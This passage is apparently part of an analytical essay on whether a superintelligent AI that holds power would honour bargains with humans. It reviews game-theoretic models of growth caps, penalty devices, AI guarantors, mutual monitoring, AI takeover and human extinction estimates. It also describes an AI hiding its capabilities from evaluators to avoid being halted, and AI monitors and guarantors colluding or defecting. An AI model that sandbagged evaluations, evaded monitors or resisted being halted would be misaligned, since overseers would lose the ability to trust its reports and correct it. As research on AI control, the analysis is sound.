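The AI could instead deliver most of what it owes before human capacity decays. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives one reason why a much stronger AI might pay in advance. (This is not the Thompson who studied Liberty ships.) Its model of "trading on credit" draws on research about bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People who expect to be robbed produce only enough to live on, so there is little to steal. A robber who wants more has to pay people before they produce it.

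In the model, an AI gets *E* from buying goods that people will make later and *I* from ignoring people altogether. It values a payoff one step later at β times its value now. It pays in advance if

β ≥ I/E

If buying from people is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 6, the AI will pay as long as it values a later payoff at 60% or more of what the same payoff would be worth now. This works because the AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet.

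Once humans have lost the ability to build a rival AI, they can't withhold a promise not to build one, the way a seller could withhold the zinc in Thompson's example. They would have to ask for compensation in advance, in the first years, because they would have nothing similar to offer later. This fits the earlier result that the human share should be largest at the beginning.

The AI could give people medicines, designs for better crops or a large stock of machines early on, and it couldn't easily make them forget how to use them. But what people most want is not to be attacked, and the AI can't deliver thirty years of that in the first year. If it handed over land, it could seize it back later. Early transfers would protect people for longer only if they helped people defend themselves or live without things the AI controlled.

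The AI might offer people defensive technology to help them hold it to the deal, but they would have trouble checking that technology. If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI capable of designing robust safeguards for humans would also be capable of making them easy to bypass. This objection is weaker for simple things like a vaccine or a wheat variety, which people can test without understanding how the AI came up with them, although a test may miss a flaw that the AI has deliberately hidden. A million lines of security software would be much harder to test.

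### Capping the AI's growth

Growth causes much of the trouble in the calculations above, which strengthens the case for Goldstein's recommended limits on growth and self-improvement. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy's observation that a declining state has much less reason for a preventive war if its rival has limited room to grow. Limiting the AI's growth could therefore both preserve human leverage and make humans less likely to attack first.

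In the earlier calculation of falling leverage, the human chance of winning a conflict fell from 0.10 to 0.011 in ten years when the AI's power grew by 20% a year. If a limit held that growth to 5% a year, the chance after ten years would be 0.039, and if the AI's power didn't grow at all, it would be 0.062. So even a perfect limit would only slow the decline, because human capacity would still be decaying.

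Any limit needs something to measure. A limit on capability, as shown by tests, would give the AI a reason to do badly on them. Mohseni models an AI that humans would halt if they knew how capable it was. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth *V* to the AI, and evaluators catch it with probability η if it hides its ability. If highly capable AIs are not too common, they all hide their ability when hiding costs less than

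(1 − η)V

If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators catch 70% of attempts to hide ability, the AI will hide its ability as long as the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 3. An AI with good intentions would do the same if it valued continuing, so finding that an AI had hidden its ability would not show that it was hostile.

Inspectors could count data centres and power stations more reliably. But better methods have made models much cheaper to train, and a limit on chips would not stop the AI from finding better ones still. The AI might also expand somewhere humans couldn't inspect. A physical limit might therefore work only for the few years in which humans could still punish violations.

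### Making the AI need people

Humans may have leverage even without a rival AI, for example if the AI needs them to mine metals, repair power lines or run chip factories. Mohseni combines this kind of leverage with the threat of damage in a single condition. An AI that doesn't care about people will accept a deal giving them the share they need only if

share humans need < (1 − θ) + γ

Here θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people, so 1 − θ is the fraction it would lose if they stopped cooperating. The term γ is the output it would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. Mohseni uses the condition for the share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI, but the same algebra works for the smaller share they need to survive.

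Suppose keeping everyone alive takes 5% of the resources. If the AI would lose 3% of its output without human workers and 4% in a conflict (γ = 0.04), the total is 7% and a deal is possible. If its output then grows tenfold but people can do only the same absolute damage, γ falls to 0.004. The total is now 3.4%, so the AI no longer accepts a deal that keeps everyone alive, even though it would still lose 3% of its output without human workers.

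Thompson is more optimistic about an AI that holds all the power. It would own whatever people produced, so robbing them of everything today would leave it with less to take tomorrow. A patient AI would tax them instead. If taking everything is worth *S* this year and *s* in each later year, and taxing is worth *T* every year, the AI taxes when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is how much it values next year relative to this one. With S at 10, s at 2 and T at 6, any δ of 0.5 or more is enough. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it can keep copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. He adds that it might even bind itself to a fixed tax so that people would work harder.

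But the model assumes that if the AI takes everything, it gets less in each later year than it would have received in taxes. This is reasonable if people produce something that the AI can't easily make itself. If the AI could use their land and electricity to get 8 a year without them, the condition would become 2δ ≥ 4, which no δ below 1 can satisfy. A patient AI would then have a stronger reason to remove people, because it gives more weight to the extra output in later years.

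Thompson replies that people would still have a comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better at making zinc, its time might be worth more on other projects, so it would leave the zinc to people. Mohseni agrees that this can make human work useful but points out that the work must be worth more to the AI than the resources people use. Horses were still useful after farmers bought tractors, yet the United States lost most of its horses and mules.

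Human work also gives people little bargaining power if the AI can buy it from several competing groups, because they will undercut each other. The owners of the only advanced chip factory would have leverage, while ten countries with similar mines would have very little unless they negotiated together. Humans who want to stay useful should therefore keep joint control of a few things the AI can't get elsewhere. There will be fewer such things as the AI builds its own factories and robots.

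### Preparing a penalty

Humans might build a device that destroys some of the AI's resources if it breaks its promise. If the device were automatic, the AI would not have to wonder whether frightened people would use it. In the original bargaining model, when humans have no chance of winning a conflict, the AI concedes at most d, the share that the conflict would destroy. A device that could reliably destroy 0.05 of everything would then be just enough to secure the 0.05 that people need.

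The device would have to keep up with the AI's growth. If it could destroy a fifth of the AI's resources at the start and those resources grew by 20% a year, it could destroy less than a twentieth of them after eight years. The AI would also have a strong reason to find and disable the device. It might copy the threatened data centres or move its most valuable equipment out of range.

An automatic device could also go off by mistake. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be 39%. Putting people in charge of the device would reduce this risk but make the threat less believable, because once the AI had broken its promise, carrying out the threat might only provoke something worse.

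A device that destroyed everything would be useless against small breaches, since nobody would trigger it over one town. Goldstein cites a 1955 suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard that opponents publish "price lists" before a war, matching each possible attack with a particular loss. An attack on a human city, for example, could be matched with the loss of one of the AI's computing clusters. Goldstein suggests this to limit a war that has already started, but such a list could also attach a smaller and more believable penalty to each step of a gradual breach. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. This would make some breaches easier to recognise, because anything the AI did across the border would be visible at once.

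Price lists work only if humans can reliably carry out the penalties, and humans would lose that ability as the AI surpassed them. An AI with many copies and spare data centres might also mind losing a cluster much less than people would mind losing a city. Humans could try to target things the AI valued more, but they might not know what those were.

### Other AIs as guarantors

Outside guarantors helped peace deals hold in many civil wars, particularly when they had enough force and their own interest in enforcing the deal. For humans facing an incumbent AI, the only guarantors with enough force might be other AIs.

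If several powerful AIs already existed, people might be able to play them off against each other. In another version of Thompson's model, each AI controls one area, and people who lose everything can move to a competitor's area. A patient AI therefore takes only part of what people have, so that they stay. This works only if people are able to leave and there is a competitor that would take less.

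As Mohseni notes, competition between AIs can lead them to offer more for human cooperation, but only up to what it is worth to them, and that falls to nothing as they learn to do without people. Copies of one model, or AIs that belong to one developer, might also bargain as a single party.

If the incumbent AI had no equals, humans would have to build a guarantor. But a guarantor strong enough to defeat the incumbent would be a rival AI, so building it would break the humans' promise not to build one. The incumbent would have to agree to the project, and perhaps help. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how two superintelligent AIs could do this by supervising the construction of a third that both trusted, then handing it power in small amounts until it could carry out the deal for them. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions a more modest option, a trusted third-party server through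 which each side learns whether the other has made a credible commitment.

Both arrangements require each side to understand the third party that guarantees the deal. Two superintelligent AIs might be able to examine a new AI thoroughly, but people cannot yet do this even with the systems they have built. If the incumbent AI understood the guarantor better than people did, it might build in a hidden loyalty to itself. People could insist on designing the guarantor alone, but the incumbent AI would then have good reason to refuse.

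A guarantor might also change sides, since the incumbent AI could offer it part of the resources promised to humans. Using many guarantors would make this harder, provided most stayed honest. Mohseni models a population of AIs that monitor one another. Some leave a share *x* to people, while others keep everything and so grow faster. The AIs that share survive only if the expected penalty for keeping everything is at least *x*.

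Suppose *x* is 0.05, monitors initially catch half of the cheats, and each cheat they catch loses a fifth of its resources. The expected penalty is 0.10, so cheats die out if they are rare. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch a smaller share of cheats as more monitors become cheats themselves. The expected penalty falls to 0.05 when half the population cheats, and if more than half cheat, the cheats take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, which would be difficult if only AIs could do the job.

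### What deals with today's AI systems show about enforcement

Researchers have also studied deals in which humans hold the power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly have their own goals but are too weak to take over. A company might pay such a system to reveal its misalignment or stop sabotaging safety research. The AI would then have to rely on a stronger party to keep its promise, as humans would with an incumbent AI.

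*Making deals with early schemers* says the main obstacle to such deals is the credibility of human promises. It proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, so that the AI would have to trust them more than the company. The foundation would invest most of the payment and release it later, once people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side. The trustees could use the ordinary legal system even though the AI isn't a legal person. But no court would have power over an incumbent AI, and the AI would probably control the better tools.

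A weaker party also has trouble checking what it is told. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that AI systems have good reason to distrust offers from humans, because humans control much of what an AI sees and remembers and often test it with invented situations. It proposes that companies never deceive an AI about deals they offer it. Companies could also choose a special phrase and never lie when it appears. If an AI harmed its own interests while helping a company, the company could compensate it.

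An incumbent AI could make similar promises to people, such as never to lie in one channel set aside for negotiations. People would still control their own memories, which would put them in a better position than today's AI systems. But if most of their news and measurements passed through computers that the AI controlled, they would have little way of finding out that it had lied.

A stronger party can make up for doubts about whether it will keep its word by offering more, although Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer may seem suspicious. In the main bargaining example, humans could expect 0.08 from fighting, and the AI would concede at most 0.28. If a broken promise would leave humans with nothing, they should accept the AI's best offer only if they think the AI is at least 29% likely to keep its word. Humans could therefore accept the offer despite a lot of distrust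 at the start. But a generous offer doesn't make the AI more likely to keep its promise later, and may make it less likely by giving the AI more to take back.

### Would the AI keep its word anyway?

The last possibility is that the AI would keep its promise without being forced to. If Anyone Builds It argues that the AI would not. It attributes people's tendency to keep promises, even when they would gain by cheating, to the way evolution shaped human emotions. The benefits of a good reputation come far in the future, and natural selection has trouble targeting them precisely, so it was easier for people to evolve a general dislike of cheating. AI training works differently and probably wouldn't produce the same emotion. Even an AI trained to value keeping promises might satisfy that value in some strange way that did people no good.

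A superintelligent AI would also have no practical reason to keep an old promise to people who could no longer punish it. Even a sincere promise made while it was young might not help, because the AI might change so much that it no longer considered itself bound, just as adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four.

People also can't tell which AIs would keep their word. Researchers at MIRI designed simple programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and two FairBots always cooperate. So a promise can influence later behaviour if the other side can tell beforehand which partners are honest. To do this with an AI, people would have to predict how it would decide after becoming superintelligent from how it works now, and nobody knows how to do that.

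The point about verification is the strongest part of this argument. The point about honour is more speculative, because it relies on an analogy with evolution and nobody has observed a superintelligent AI. If Anyone Builds It also accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their training taught them to talk like honourable people. A limit on self-improvement could therefore also help by making it more likely that the AI that made the promise is still recognisably the same one years later.

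Thompson doesn't expect AIs to be honourable either, but argues that catastrophe isn't inevitable. In his models, the worst outcome happens only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, as a polluting factory might. He suggests that people could offer it something to stop, if the agreement weren't too difficult to define and enforce. But it would be hard to find anything to offer such an AI, so his conclusion is most useful for the early years, while people still produce something the AI wants.

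Even without trade, a slight concern for people might be enough for the AI to spare them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI which took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. It might care about them a little itself, or expect others, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing them. He thinks there is around a 20% chance that such a motivation would fail to protect people from the AI's industrial expansion. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives 68%, close to his estimate of a 70% chance that the motivation would exist and be enough.

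He still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction at around 25%, partly because an AI's slight concern for people would probably not outweigh its strategic reasons for killing them. All these numbers are his personal guesses about a subject he calls very speculative. They exclude cases in which the AI gained its power through deals with humans that it largely kept, so they don't estimate how likely an AI is to keep its promise.

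A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that an AI with slight concern for people wouldn't necessarily spend even a small share of its resources on them. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Saving the Earth might take only a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, but that might still be a galaxy, which the AI could use for something it preferred. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up that small share. He thinks this is a fairly natural motivation, and notes that even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

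Mohseni's model helps to locate the disagreement. The AI gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. If it no longer needs people, it will leave them as well off as before only if α is at least

κx / (κx + b)

where κ is how much the AI achieves with each unit of resources, *x* is the share people need, and *b* is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in his units. If *x* is 0.05, the required weight is 0.44 when κ is 10 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. If *x* is only a billionth, a weight of under two in a million is enough, even with κ at 1,000. These weights depend on the units chosen for each side's welfare, but they show why people can disagree so strongly about how much concern is enough.

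The requirement rises towards 1 only if the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit relative to what people need. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it could be false. An AI that had nearly everything it wanted, or cared less and less about each additional galaxy, could spare people even if it cared about them only weakly. Humans making a deal would have to guess which kind of AI they faced and what it would want after many years of changing itself.

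Even an AI that cared enough to keep people alive might not keep the deal. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive only as computer simulations of their brains might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources, and that preserving the Earth would use more, though probably less than a billionth. An AI that cared very little about people might choose the simulations because they use less, or it might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. People would then survive without the territory the AI had promised them.
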